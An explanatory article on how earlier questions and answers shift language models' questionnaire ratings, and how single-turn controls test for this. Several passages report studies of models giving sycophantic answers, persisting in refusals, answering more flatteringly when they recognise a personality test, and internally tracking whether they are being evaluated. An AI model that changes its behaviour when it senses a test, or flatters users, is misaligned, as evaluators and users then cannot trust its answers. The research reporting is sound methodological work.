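# How earlier questions and answers shift a language model's survey responses, and how to test for it with single-turn controls

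## What a model sees when it takes a questionnaire

A large language model is a program that continues a passage of text by computing a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Software then picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way. Researchers now give these models questionnaires to find out which opinions, moral judgments or personality traits they tend to express, or to use them as a cheap substitute for human respondents.

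Pollsters have known for decades that an earlier question can change the answer to a later one, which they call an order effect. Language models show order effects too, partly because the text they continue includes the earlier questions and answers. A researcher can inspect this text and remove those questions and answers. In a *single-turn control*, the researcher asks each question in a new conversation, with the scenario it refers to but no other questions or answers, and compares the ratings with those from an ordinary run.

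### Two scenarios, six questions

The mechanics are easier to follow with a questionnaire in hand. This one is invented, and it consists of two short scenarios of wrongdoing.

> *The colleague.* Nadia keeps the accounts of a small firm. She mistakenly pays a supplier 900 euros too much, and the firm never gets the money back. She notices the next morning and alters the records so nobody will find out. *The neighbour.* Victor backs his car into the fence he shares with the family next door and breaks two panels. When they ask about it, he says the wind did it.

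Six questions follow, three after each scenario:

1. How responsible is Nadia for the firm's loss? (1 = not at all, 7 = fully)
2. How much blame does Nadia deserve? (1 = none, 7 = a great deal)
3. How severe a penalty does Nadia deserve? (1 = no penalty, 7 = a very severe one)
4. How responsible is Victor for the damage to the fence? (same scale as question 1)
5. How much blame does Victor deserve? (same scale as question 2)
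6. How severe a penalty does Victor deserve? (same scale as question 3)

The numbers 1 to 7 form a rating scale, a set of answers ordered from less of something to more. Analysts usually average such ratings, which treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 6 to 7.

### The transcript goes in again with every question

A language model keeps nothing between requests, even though a chat window shows one continuous conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the caller sends the whole conversation so far every time. In the guide's sample code, a request that contains only a greeting counts as 12 input tokens, and a request that contains the greeting, Claude's reply and a new question counts as 30. OpenAI's guide to conversation state likewise calls each text-generation request "independent and stateless".

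Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, so that the caller sends only the new message (at Anthropic this is a beta feature). The model still receives the earlier turns as input, and OpenAI bills every earlier token in the chain as an input token.

A *session* is one conversation in which a model answers several survey questions with the earlier exchanges kept in its input. For the questionnaire above, the researcher's program makes six requests. The first contains the instructions, Nadia's story and question 1. The fourth contains the instructions, Nadia's story, questions 1 to 3, the model's three ratings, Victor's story and question 4. If those ratings were 7, 6 and 5, those digits are part of the input text, like the fence in Victor's story.

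The *session context* is everything from earlier in the session that the model receives when it answers the current question. It can include more than the visible ratings. Some models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI lets callers feed the reasoning from earlier turns into later ones. If a caller does this, the input for the question about Victor also includes the model's reasoning about Nadia's conduct.

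Anthropic notes that previous turns need not originate from Claude, so a researcher can replace the model's 7 with a 2 and send the altered transcript. The 2 is a *scripted answer*, and using scripted answers makes controlled experiments on earlier answers possible. Because answers can be scripted, "the model's own answer" here means only the text in the part of the transcript reserved for the model's turns.

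*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes an autoregressive model as defining a probability distribution over the next token given the preceding text. The software draws the rating from that distribution, and the *sampling temperature*, T, affects how likely each token is to be drawn. The software divides the model's raw score z for each token by T before it turns scores into probabilities, so the probability of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T). If only the digits 5 and 6 are possible and 6 scores one unit higher, then 6 comes up in 73% of draws at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing 6 approaches 100%.

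Chance matters more in a session than in a single question. If the model happens to sample a 5 instead of a 6 for question 1, the input to all five later questions changes, so the later answers can differ between two sessions with identical wording.

### Session, battery, single item

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source Python framework for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three ways of presenting the questions. Sequential presentation is the paper's term for the session. A *battery* is a single prompt that contains all the questions and requests all the answers in one reply. Single-item presentation, which is the single-turn control, gives each question a new context. When the questions refer to a scenario, as they do with Nadia and Victor, the scenario has to be repeated with each question.

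The table shows what precedes a given answer under each presentation. It also lists the resource use that Kreutner and colleagues counted for one simulated respondent who rated 16 social groups from 0 (cold feelings) to 100 (warm feelings).

| Presentation | Survey material before answer k | Requests | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | questions 1 to k, answers 1 to k − 1 | 16 | 8,216 |
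| Battery | all questions, answers 1 to k − 1 | 1 | 723 |
| Single item | question k | 16 | 4,288 |

The single-item requests average 268 tokens. The session makes the same number of requests but uses 3,928 more tokens in total, because each request repeats the earlier questions and answers. Request k carries k − 1 earlier exchanges, so the 16 requests carry 0 + 1 + … + 15 = 120 copies of an exchange, at about 33 tokens each. At that rate, the session's last request is roughly 760 tokens long, and about 490 of those are earlier questions and answers.

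Researchers who want a model to resemble a human participant often ask it the questions in one session. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a study of kidney allocation, treats each session as one participant.

A battery of questions isn't a single-turn control, even though it takes a single turn. The model writes its reply from left to right, so by the time it reaches question 4, its answers to questions 1 to 3 are already part of the text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCBO*, point out that later answers in a batch can condition on earlier ones, "but not vice versa". Their method for predicting how real respondents would answer social surveys uses this by placing the easier questions first, so that a correct prediction of how important religion is to someone can help predict that person's view on same-sex marriage. This dependence is useful for forecasting,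 but it spoils the measurement for a researcher who wants to know how a model rates Victor when Nadia isn't mentioned.

A second difference is that a battery puts all the questions in the prompt before the model writes its first rating. Kreutner and colleagues use the first question as a baseline in one of their analyses, because there the model has no answers to other questions in context under any of the three presentations. But in a battery it does have the other questions in context. When it rates Nadia's responsibility, the penalty question and Victor's lie are already in its input. In a session, the first request can be word for word the same as the corresponding request in the single-turn control.

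*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) provides some direct evidence that the choice matters. It compared asking for several judgments together with asking for each separately, drawing 30 samples per condition from GPT-5, and reports statistically significant differences on many criteria across the models it tested. This kind of comparison cannot separate the effect of the other answers from the effect of the other questions, because a battery includes both.

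### Order effects in people

None of this began with language models. On 6 and 7 September 1997 the polling firm Gallup asked half of a sample of 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton, then president, was honest and trustworthy, and then asked them the same about his vice-president, Al Gore. The other half got the two questions in the opposite order. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, give the shares who said yes:

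| | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Clinton scored seven points higher when people were asked about him after Gore, and Gore scored eight points lower when they were asked about him after Clinton. The gap between them was 18 points when each came first and 3 when each came second. The "asked first" column is the control, because those respondents had not yet been asked about the other man. If we treat each half of about 500 people as a simple random sample, the two shifts are roughly 2.2 and 2.6 standard errors, so they are unlikely to be noise, though their exact size is uncertain.

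Survey researchers classify order effects by direction. In *assimilation* a later answer moves towards the earlier material, and in *contrast* it moves away. The Clinton–Gore result is an example of assimilation. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives another, from November 2008. When the question about Democratic leaders came first, 82% of respondents wanted them to work with the Republicans, and 81% then wanted Republican leaders to work with Barack Obama. When the Republican question came first, 66% wanted cooperation from Republican leaders, and 71% then wanted it from Democratic leaders. The two percentages are close within each group, and both are higher in the group that got the Democratic question first.

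Pew Research Center cites a poll from October 2003 as an example of a contrast effect. When asked about legal agreements that would give gay and lesbian couples the same rights as married couples, 37% of respondents were in favor if no question about same-sex marriage came just before, and 45% if one did. The order made no significant difference to answers on same-sex marriage, so one question can affect answers to another without being affected in return. *Attitudes towards assisted dying are influenced by question wording and order*, a 2016 survey experiment, reports a similar pattern in a moral questionnaire. Respondents who got the most controversial cases first gave higher ratings to the milder ones.

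Question order does not always affect people's answers. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 members of a German online panel about political solidarity with Germany and with Europe, in both orders, and found no effect.

One explanation for these effects is that people often don't have an opinion ready and form one when asked. In *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, Wang and Busemeyer (2015) argue that information carried over from the preceding question serves as context for constructing the next answer. With a language model, this information is literally carried over, because the program sends the earlier questions and answers again with each new question. A pollster can't make a respondent forget an earlier question. Shuffling the questions spreads the influence evenly over the questionnaire but doesn't remove it, as Pew Research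 Center notes. To get an uninfluenced answer to each of six questions, a pollster would need six groups of people, while a researcher testing a model needs only six new conversations.

### Anchoring on one's own answer

Earlier material can affect a rating in the six-question session in two ways. In *within-scenario anchoring*, an earlier answer about a scenario pulls a later answer about the same scenario toward it. After giving Nadia a 7 for responsibility, a model might give her a 6 for blame, where it would have given a 5 if asked only about blame. In *across-scenario carryover*, earlier scenarios and the answers to them influence answers about a new scenario, and this can raise or lower ratings. After a scenario about falsified accounts, a model may give a lie about a fence low ratings because it seems petty by comparison, which is a contrast effect, or it may continue to give high ratings.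 Only anchoring can affect questions 2 and 3, only carryover can affect question 4, and both can affect questions 5 and 6.

The term "anchoring" comes from psychology, where the classic experiment had a different setup. In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among participants who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65.

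In the wheel experiment, the number came from outside and had no bearing on the question. In a session, the number is the model's own earlier answer. Armstrong (2026) observes in *Written Once, Read Differently* that the conversation in such cases contains no request for the model to agree with itself. The earlier answer is also relevant to the next question. Somebody who is fully responsible for a loss may well deserve more blame for it, so Nadia's conduct could account for both a high responsibility rating and a high blame rating without any anchoring. That explanation was unavailable for the wheel because the experimenters had chosen the number. To test whether the 7 for responsibility affected the 6 for blame, a researcher needs at least the same model's blame rating when no 7 is in the text.

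## How an earlier answer changes a later one

Suppose a model gives Victor a 6 for blame in a session and a 5 when a researcher asks about Victor alone. Something earlier in the session changed the rating, but the researcher can't tell what it was from the two numbers. At least five mechanisms could produce such a gap, and they would have different effects on the answers to the six questions about Nadia and Victor.

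| Mechanism | What does the work | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the earlier answer | the judgment behind the rating | A 7 for Nadia's responsibility raises her blame rating, and a scripted 2 lowers it |
| Copying the option | the digit, whatever it means | A run of 6s makes another 6 more likely, for Victor as well as Nadia, even if the scale now runs the other way |
| Comparison with an earlier scenario | Nadia's story | Victor's ratings fall after a graver story, even with Nadia's ratings deleted from the transcript |
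| Recognising a test | the number and type of questions | Answers move towards the socially approved end, whatever the earlier ratings were |
| The question itself | the wording of the earlier questions | The later rating moves by the same amount after a scripted 2 as after a scripted 7 |

Several of these effects can occur at once, and some push in opposite directions. If Nadia's 7s raise Victor's ratings by half a point and the comparison with her falsified accounts lowers them by half a point, the session and the single-turn control will give the same average. A researcher could then wrongly conclude that context has no effect.

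Researchers have experimentally varied the earlier answer, whether the prompt announces a personality test, and whether a rating question appears. Copying and comparison could explain some of the data, but none of the experiments below isolates either one.

### Agreement with the earlier answer

In its simplest form, agreement is repetition. Kang models two yes/no questions, A and B, by assuming that with probability r the model repeats its answer to A, and otherwise answers B as though B had come first. If p_A and p_B are the shares of Yes when each question comes first, then

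share of Yes to B after A = r·p_A + (1 − r)·p_B

This differs from p_B by r(p_A − p_B), so the answers to B move towards the answers to A, and they move furthest when the two questions usually get very different answers. The Clinton–Gore poll fits this formula. Gore lost 8 of a possible 18 points and Clinton gained 7, so r is about 0.4 in both orders. But the formula does badly on human surveys in general. Kang cites an earlier test in which the size of the order effect had a correlation of only 0.04 with the difference between the questions.

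Kang also allows for the possibility that a model repeats a Yes more often than a No. Suppose two questions each get 50% Yes when asked first, and r is 0.6 after a Yes and 0.2 after a No. The share of Yes answers to B then rises to 60%, whereas the symmetrical formula predicts no change. From the totals alone, a researcher couldn't tell whether the model was keeping to its earlier judgments or simply tended to say Yes.

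To test whether the earlier answer itself has an effect, a researcher has to change that answer and nothing else. Armstrong did this with 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They came from four families and had 0.5 to 73 billion parameters. Nineteen were instruction-tuned, or trained further to follow instructions, and three were base models, which have only learned to continue text.

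The materials cover 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, with six yes/no questions about each. For chess, these include *Is chess a sport?*, *Is chess a game?* and *Is chess dangerous?* Six questions make 30 ordered pairs, so there are 3,600 pairs across the 120 topics. Each conversation has one question, a scripted Yes or No in the model's turn, and then a second question about the same topic. The Yes and No versions of a conversation differ in only one token, so that token must cause any difference in the model's next answer.

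Armstrong calls this difference the coupling and measures it in log-odds:

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | Yes to q₁) − ℓ(q₂ | No to q₁), where ℓ = ln[P(Yes) / P(No)]

If a model says Yes to q₂ with probability 80% after a Yes and 60% after a No, the log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, and the coupling is their difference, 0.98. A positive coupling means that the model is more likely to say Yes to q₂ after a Yes than after a No.

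Log-odds are useful here because, in about two thirds of the test pairs, the instruction-tuned models gave their answer to q₂ a probability of at least 99% when it was asked alone. Reducing the log-odds of a 99% answer by 2 lowers its probability only to 93%, while the same reduction takes a 50% answer down to 12%. The coupling can therefore be large even where a researcher who samples answers would see hardly any change. Switching the first answer changed the probability of a Yes to q₂ by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the remaining one, Qwen3-0.6B.

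In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a Yes to one question made a Yes to a later question more likely for fewer than half of the pairs. The share of pairs with this positive coupling ranged from 12% to 100% across the 19 models. Some negative couplings reflect logical consistency. For example, calling a tomato a fruit is a reason not to call it a vegetable.

However, logic can't explain the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which changed with the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) even though the questions, the scripted answers and the relation between fruit and vegetables stayed the same. The model had positive coupling in 12% of pairs with instructions to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey, and in 81% with instructions to answer as a helpful assistant. The five other models that Armstrong ran under both prompts changed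 by at most 17 percentage points. Still, researchers who simulate respondents usually assign the model a persona, and a pilot without the persona could give them the wrong sign for the coupling.

### What the answer leaves behind inside the model

While a model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer of the network updates that list. Armstrong recorded the list at the scripted answer, once with Yes and once with No, and subtracted the No list from the Yes list. The difference is the question's *commitment direction*, which points from the state after answering No to the state after answering Yes.

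Each question has its own arrow, which Armstrong computed from conversations that contained only that question. If the arrows for two questions point the same way, a Yes to one tends to favour a Yes to the other. On things that played no part in choosing the layer, the rank correlation between the similarity of two arrows and the coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across the 22 models. Some of this correlation could arise because similar questions have similar arrows. After Armstrong controlled for similarity in the wording and in the model's state before answering, correlations of 0.27 to 0.68 remained.

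These are still correlations. To test for causation, Armstrong averaged the arrows into one shared direction for each model and *ablated* it, which means replacing the part of the model's state along that direction with its average value on ordinary text, at every token and throughout a band of layers. This left at most 15% of the coupling in any model, and at most 17% in any group of pairs sorted by the model's confidence. Ablating a random direction left at least 75%. So the coupling in each model depends almost entirely on one direction, which is the same for questions about chess, tomatoes and politicians.

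The effect of this direction on the later answer varies a great deal. Armstrong pushed the model's state a fixed distance towards Yes and recorded the effect on the next answer. In the three base models, the push moved that answer towards No for 0 to 21% of questions. The figure was 14 to 49% in the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, and 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The reversal by system prompt also appears in that last model's attention heads (components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones). Ten heads accounted for the whole coupling under the survey prompt, and the same ten pushed the other way under the assistant prompt.

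Using ablation to try to prevent order effects in a session can damage the model's general abilities. In Gemma-2-27B, it multiplied perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 15 and lowered the model's score on a standard knowledge test by 23 points. In three Qwen3 models, it raised perplexity by 44 to 86%. Most of this damage came from applying ablation to the first token of the conversation, on which many models concentrate their attention. When Armstrong exempted that token, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

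Even with the exemption, ablation still changed some answers to standalone questions. Sixteen of the 19 models kept at least 90% of their standalone answers, but Qwen2.5-0.5B kept 78%, Qwen3-4B 66% and Qwen3-1.7B 60%. The direction evidently reflects part of a model's general leaning towards Yes or No as well as its last answer. Ablation therefore can't replace the single-turn control, which is meant to measure those standalone answers. It also requires access to a model's internals, which companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give outside researchers for their commercial models.

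It is unclear how far the results carry over to a questionnaire with seven-point ratings. Armstrong notes that generated or graded answers may affect the model differently from scripted one-word answers. Few models would answer No to *Is chess a game?*, so when that answer is scripted, the next one may partly reflect how odd it is. The Qwen3 models also ran with their extended reasoning off.

### Falling back into the same behaviour

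A later answer can repeat the behaviour of an earlier one even when their content differs. For example, a model that has just refused a request might be more likely to refuse the next one. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in refusals, false answers to factual questions, and sycophancy, the tendency to go along with whatever the user believes. They built conversations from existing test questions and marked whether each reply showed the behaviour.

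One measure of this effect adds the probability that a model repeats a behaviour from the previous turn to the probability that it doesn't show the behaviour when the previous turn didn't either. If the previous turn made no difference, the sum would be 1. In three open-weight models the sum averaged 1.31, which means the behaviour was on average 31 percentage points more likely after a turn that showed it than after one that didn't.

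That figure exaggerates the influence of the earlier reply because the researchers placed similar questions next to each other. Even a model with no memory of the first request would refuse two dangerous requests in a row. Simhi and colleagues therefore ran a further analysis on a Llama 3.1 model, holding the question fixed and comparing histories that ended in the behaviour with histories that didn't. The table shows both sets of results, converted to percentage points.

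| Behaviour (dataset) | Excess over all consecutive turns, three models | Excess with the question held fixed, one model |
|---|---|---|
| False answers (Natural Questions) | 13 | 3 |
| False answers (TriviaQA) | 12 | 3 |
| Refusal (SORRY-Bench) | 57 | 17 |
| Refusal (Do-Not-Answer) | 59 | 5 |
| Sycophancy (user is right but unsure) | 33 | 20 |
| Sycophancy (user is wrong but confident) | 14 | 13 |

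The columns come from different models and different selections of questions, so the drop from one to the other is only a rough guide. It suggests that much of the apparent persistence in refusals came from the requests. The remaining persistence, up to 20 points, is better evidence that the earlier reply had an effect. This evidence is weaker than Armstrong's because Simhi and colleagues obtained the two kinds of history by sorting conversations that the model had generated, so the histories differ in more than one token.

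When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that neighbouring ones were unrelated, the persistence largely disappeared. With related questions, the most recent turn had the strongest influence, and turns two and three steps back had a smaller one. If ratings follow the same pattern, Nadia's penalty rating should affect Victor's responsibility rating more than her responsibility rating does, and earlier answers should shift later ones less in a survey that jumps between unrelated subjects than in one with twenty similar stories of wrongdoing.

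### Copying the option

A user can often teach a language model a new task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, which is called *few-shot learning*. The model continues the pattern in the examples. A session resembles such a prompt because it is a series of questions, each followed by a digit. After five 6s in a row, another 6 is a natural continuation, whatever the sixth question is. Armstrong likens the model's own earlier answer to an example in a few-shot prompt.

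Copying, unlike agreement, ignores what the answers mean. Suppose the researcher reverses the scale after Nadia's questions, so that 1 now means full responsibility. When the questions return to Nadia, a model that agrees with its earlier harsh judgment should switch to low numbers, while a model that copies should keep giving high ones. Copying should also get stronger as identical answers accumulate, and it should carry over easily from one scenario to the next.

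Armstrong's data show some of this behaviour. A model that copied the word Yes would show positive coupling for every pair, including fruit and vegetable. Qwen3-0.6B did so for all of its pairs, and the base version of Mistral 7B for 93%. Copying is plausible in both, because Qwen3-0.6B is very small and the base Mistral has only learned to continue text. But simple copying can't explain the results for most instruction-tuned models, in which a Yes more often than not made the next Yes less likely.

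The label may also matter apart from what it stands for. When Kang swapped the labels for yes and no, the results for several question pairs changed. This was a pilot on a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which gave nearly the same answer every time for 17 of 18 pairs. The pilot shows that labels can affect answers, but it provides little evidence about whether the model copied them from the earlier turn.

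### Comparison with an earlier scenario

A model needs a standard to rate a scenario against, and it can take one from an earlier scenario. If it uses Nadia's falsified accounts as the standard for serious wrongdoing, it gives Victor's lie a lower rating than it would have if his story had come first.

Comparison doesn't require any earlier ratings. If the researcher deletes Nadia's scores but leaves her story in the transcript, the model can still compare the two scenarios, but it has no scores to agree with or copy. The direction of the shift depends on which scenario is worse. Putting a trivial offence before Victor's should raise his ratings, and putting a murder there should lower them. Copying should have the opposite effect, because the model would rate the murder high and then repeat those ratings for Victor.

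For language models, this explanation rests mainly on analogy with people, such as the respondents who rated mild cases of assisted dying more highly after seeing controversial ones. The negative couplings in Armstrong's study do not show contrast between scenarios, because both questions in each pair concern the same thing and the two versions of the conversation differ only in the scripted answer. The shuffled conversations of Simhi and colleagues involve different subjects, but they show whether a behaviour persists, not how a model sets the ends of a scale.

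### Recognising a test

People tend to present themselves well when they know their personality is being assessed, which psychologists call *social desirability bias*. The best-known study of this bias in language models is *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), by Salecha, Ireland and colleagues. It is now mainly of historical interest because it used GPT-4 and other models of that generation. The researchers gave the models a 100-item test of the Big Five personality traits, putting between 1 and 20 questions in each prompt and starting a new chat for every batch.

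As the batches grew, GPT-4's scores moved towards the traits people admire. On a five-point scale, extraversion rose from 3.00 with one question per prompt to 3.74 with twenty, and neuroticism fell from 2.87 to 2.02. The average change across the five traits was 0.82 points, or 1.20 times the standard deviation among people. When the researchers showed the models five random items and asked about the source, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey as the source more than 90% of the time. PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time and GPT-3.5 45%.

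Copying an earlier answer doesn't explain this pattern well, because repeating a digit in a test that mixes ordinary and reverse-scored items pulls trait scores towards the middle of the scale, and these scores moved away from the middle. A general tendency to agree with statements doesn't fully explain it either. When Salecha and colleagues reworded every item so that agreement counted against the trait, the shift fell by about half, to 0.37 points.

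In the study's one intervention on recognition, Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 in the prompt that it was completing a Big Five survey. Even a single item then drew answers about as desirable as those in a batch of five. Recognition is therefore enough to produce the shift, but it may not be the cause in an unannounced batch, which also contains other items and answers. Because each batch was a battery, the experiment doesn't show how the effect would build up over a session.

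O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, found the same shift in questionnaires on anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. O'Malley asked four models to answer as a random member of the public, with either one item per request or the whole questionnaire at once. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were significantly healthier when the items came together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27.

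On the drinking questionnaire, though, the same model shifted in the opposite direction and reported drinking more when it saw all the items together, which a simple bias toward socially desirable answers would not predict. O'Malley also notes that a full questionnaire makes the prompt longer and mixes items of different tone, either of which could shift the answers even without recognition by the model. O'Malley proposes surrounding each item with neutral filler of the same length. The four models were surveyed in April 2025 and have since been superseded.

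Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented people, telling the models once to answer honestly and once to make the best possible impression. Ratings shifted a lot between the two. The shift was much smaller when the models had to choose between two statements that were about equally flattering. The models were told to make a good impression, so this isn't evidence that they do it unprompted in a session. But the result does predict that if a model's answers shift because it recognises a test, the shift should be smaller when no option looks better than another.

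A model that never mentions being tested may still have recognised the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it examined carried information in its internal states about whether it was being evaluated, and that only part of this information appeared in the output. Suspicion did appear in the output in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), where models played characters who answered a series of prompts in one continuous conversation. A character with a sceptical personality complained of a "lightning round" of scenarios, and such suspicions grew stronger as the conversation went on. Each character answered each item only once, so this is more an illustration than a measurement.

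It is unclear which way recognising a questionnaire would shift a model's ratings of blame and punishment. Most people would rather be conscientious than neurotic, but strict and lenient judges can both seem respectable. A model that recognised a moral psychology questionnaire might give milder ratings, more consistent ones, or the ratings it had learned that participants in such studies usually give.

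### The effect of being asked

An earlier question could affect a later answer even if the model's answer to the earlier question had no effect. For example, a question about punishment brings that topic into the conversation whether the model answers 2 or 7.

The most direct evidence that a rating question disturbs a model comes from measurements of the model's internal state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tracked four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, in eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, over 100 conversations of ten turns each. To measure wellbeing, for example, they instructed each model to be happy in some responses and sad in others, and found the direction in its internal state that separated the two. A *probe* then measures the model's position along that direction at any point in a conversation.

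Researchers asked the model at each turn to rate how happy it was from 0 to 9, and to rate the other states in the same way. They compared the probe score at the start of its reply with the score at the start of the reply it gave when the conversation continued without the question. The rating question shifted the score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's previous response, which has nothing to do with feelings, shifted it by the same median amount, so the shift doesn't depend on the subject of the question.

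The rating question also left the model's probe scores only weakly correlated with those in the undisturbed conversation. Scores at the start of consecutive replies normally had a median correlation of 0.50. When Martorell and Bianchi compared the reply to a rating question with the reply in the undisturbed conversation, the correlation was 0.12. The rating followed the probe score after the question more closely than the score before it. Averaged over the models, the association was between 0.09 and 0.33 after the question, depending on the state, and between 0.02 and 0.11 before. When the researchers shifted a model's state along the relevant direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the state does influence the rating, but the question largely produces that state.

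Martorell and Bianchi varied whether a question was present and measured the change in the model's internal state during its reply to that same question. They removed each question and its rating before the conversation went on, to leave later turns untouched, so they didn't measure whether the disturbance lasts long enough to shift the next rating. A single-turn control also contains the current question, so the disturbance from that question is present in both the session and the control. Only lasting effects of the earlier questions could make the two differ. The results also come from relatively small models, and the disturbance shrank somewhat as the models got larger.

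Armstrong's coupling can't measure the effect of asking the first question, because that question is present after both the Yes and the No, and its effect cancels in the subtraction. The model in the earlier example said Yes to q₂ 80% of the time after a Yes and 60% after a No. If it says Yes 50% of the time when q₂ is asked alone, the earlier exchange raised the figure whichever answer it contained. The coupling would still be 0.98 if the standalone figure were 70%.

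## Choosing between a session and isolated questions

Asking each question alone prevents earlier exchanges from changing a rating, but some research is about answers that people or models give in sequence. The right format depends on whether the researcher wants to know how a model answers one particular question, how it compares with people who completed the whole questionnaire, or how a single imagined person would answer all of it.

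### How a model answers the question itself

If the aim is to find out how a model rates Victor's blame, the input should not mention Nadia. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested 18 models this way. They put each questionnaire item in its own prompt, so the other items couldn't influence which point on the rating scale the model chose. They criticise earlier studies that ran a questionnaire as one long interview, because each response in such an interview "is not an independent event".

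Dependence between answers can distort the statistics that psychologists use to check whether a set of questions measures one thing. The best known of these is Cronbach's alpha, which for k questions is

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

Suppose a researcher runs the three questions about Nadia many times, and each rating has a variance of 1. If the ratings are uncorrelated, their total has a variance of 3 and alpha is 0. If anchoring gives every pair of ratings a correlation of 0.5, the total has a variance of 6 and alpha is 0.75, which many psychologists would accept. The researcher would then attribute the consistency to the questionnaire, when it came from the earlier answers in the transcript.

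Psychologists also compute alpha from the answers of people who saw earlier questions. People differ from one another in lasting ways, so their answers can correlate even without the influence of those questions. But repeated runs of one prompt differ only by chance, so any correlation between answers in a session has to come from the session context.

Isolation creates the opposite problem. If a researcher asks question 1 in a hundred new conversations and question 2 in a hundred others, nothing links any answer to question 1 with a particular answer to question 2, so alpha will be about 0 however good the questionnaire is. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided this by combining 50 short self-descriptions, 5 introductory phrases and 5 wordings of the scale into 1,250 profiles. They paired each profile with each of the 419 items, which produced 523,750 responses per model. Averaged over the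 personality scales, the reliability figures for Flan-PaLM 62B, an instruction-tuned model, were in the mid to high 0.90s. For the base model of the same size, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67. These models are long out of date, but the result shows that answers can be consistent without a shared transcript. Some of the consistency may come from the wording that all the prompts in a profile share.

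The order of the options can affect a model's answer even when a question is asked in isolation. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of wrongs, one pair per prompt, and asked which was worse. They used the choices to rank seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness, in six sets of scenarios per model. Swapping the two wrongs in each pair changed the ranking, or how the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 sets. A single-turn control for a question like this should therefore include both orders of the options.

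One argument for keeping the context is that real conversations have a history, which is the reasoning behind CAPE, a framework for giving models personality tests with earlier exchanges in the context. This argument supports using a session only if its history resembles that of the real conversations. Few people who ask a chatbot about a broken fence have just had it answer a series of rating questions. To predict how a model will behave in customer service, a researcher should put customer-service exchanges before the question.

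### How a model compares with people

Researchers who compare models with people often give the model the same questions in the same order as the human participants, as in the kidney-allocation study, so that any difference in the answers can be attributed to a difference between the model and the people. This works only if question order affects both equally.

Question order affects people's moral judgments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Their follow-up, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway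 boxcar at the cost of one life. In Switch, someone diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other case was either Push, in which someone pushes a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. The scale ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

| | Rated first | Rated second |
|---|---|---|
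| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |

The ratings moved towards the other case, an effect called assimilation. Switch moved furthest, by 0.62 standard deviations. When Switch came first, 24% of participants gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first. The researchers found no sign that philosophers were less affected than other participants. Telling participants to reflect and making them wait 15 seconds before answering didn't reduce the effect either. Effects on general principles were less stable. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases shifted philosophers' support for one principle by 16 percentage points, but the follow-up didn't reproduce this.

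Now suppose a researcher wants to compare a model with these people on Switch. Let H and M be the average ratings from people and from the model when Switch comes first, and let h and m be the changes when it comes second. If both rate Switch second, the difference between them is

(M + m) − (H + h) = (M − H) + (m − h)

The matched procedure gives the difference in first answers, M − H, only if m equals h. Comparing the model's single-turn rating with people's second-position rating gives (M − H) − h instead. In this study h is 1 point, so matching brings the result closer to M − H if m is between 0 and 2, and takes it further away if m is below 0 or above 2. For example, a model that agreed exactly with people on first answers but shifted by 2.5 points would look 1.5 points harsher than people in the matched comparison and 1 point more lenient in the unmatched one.

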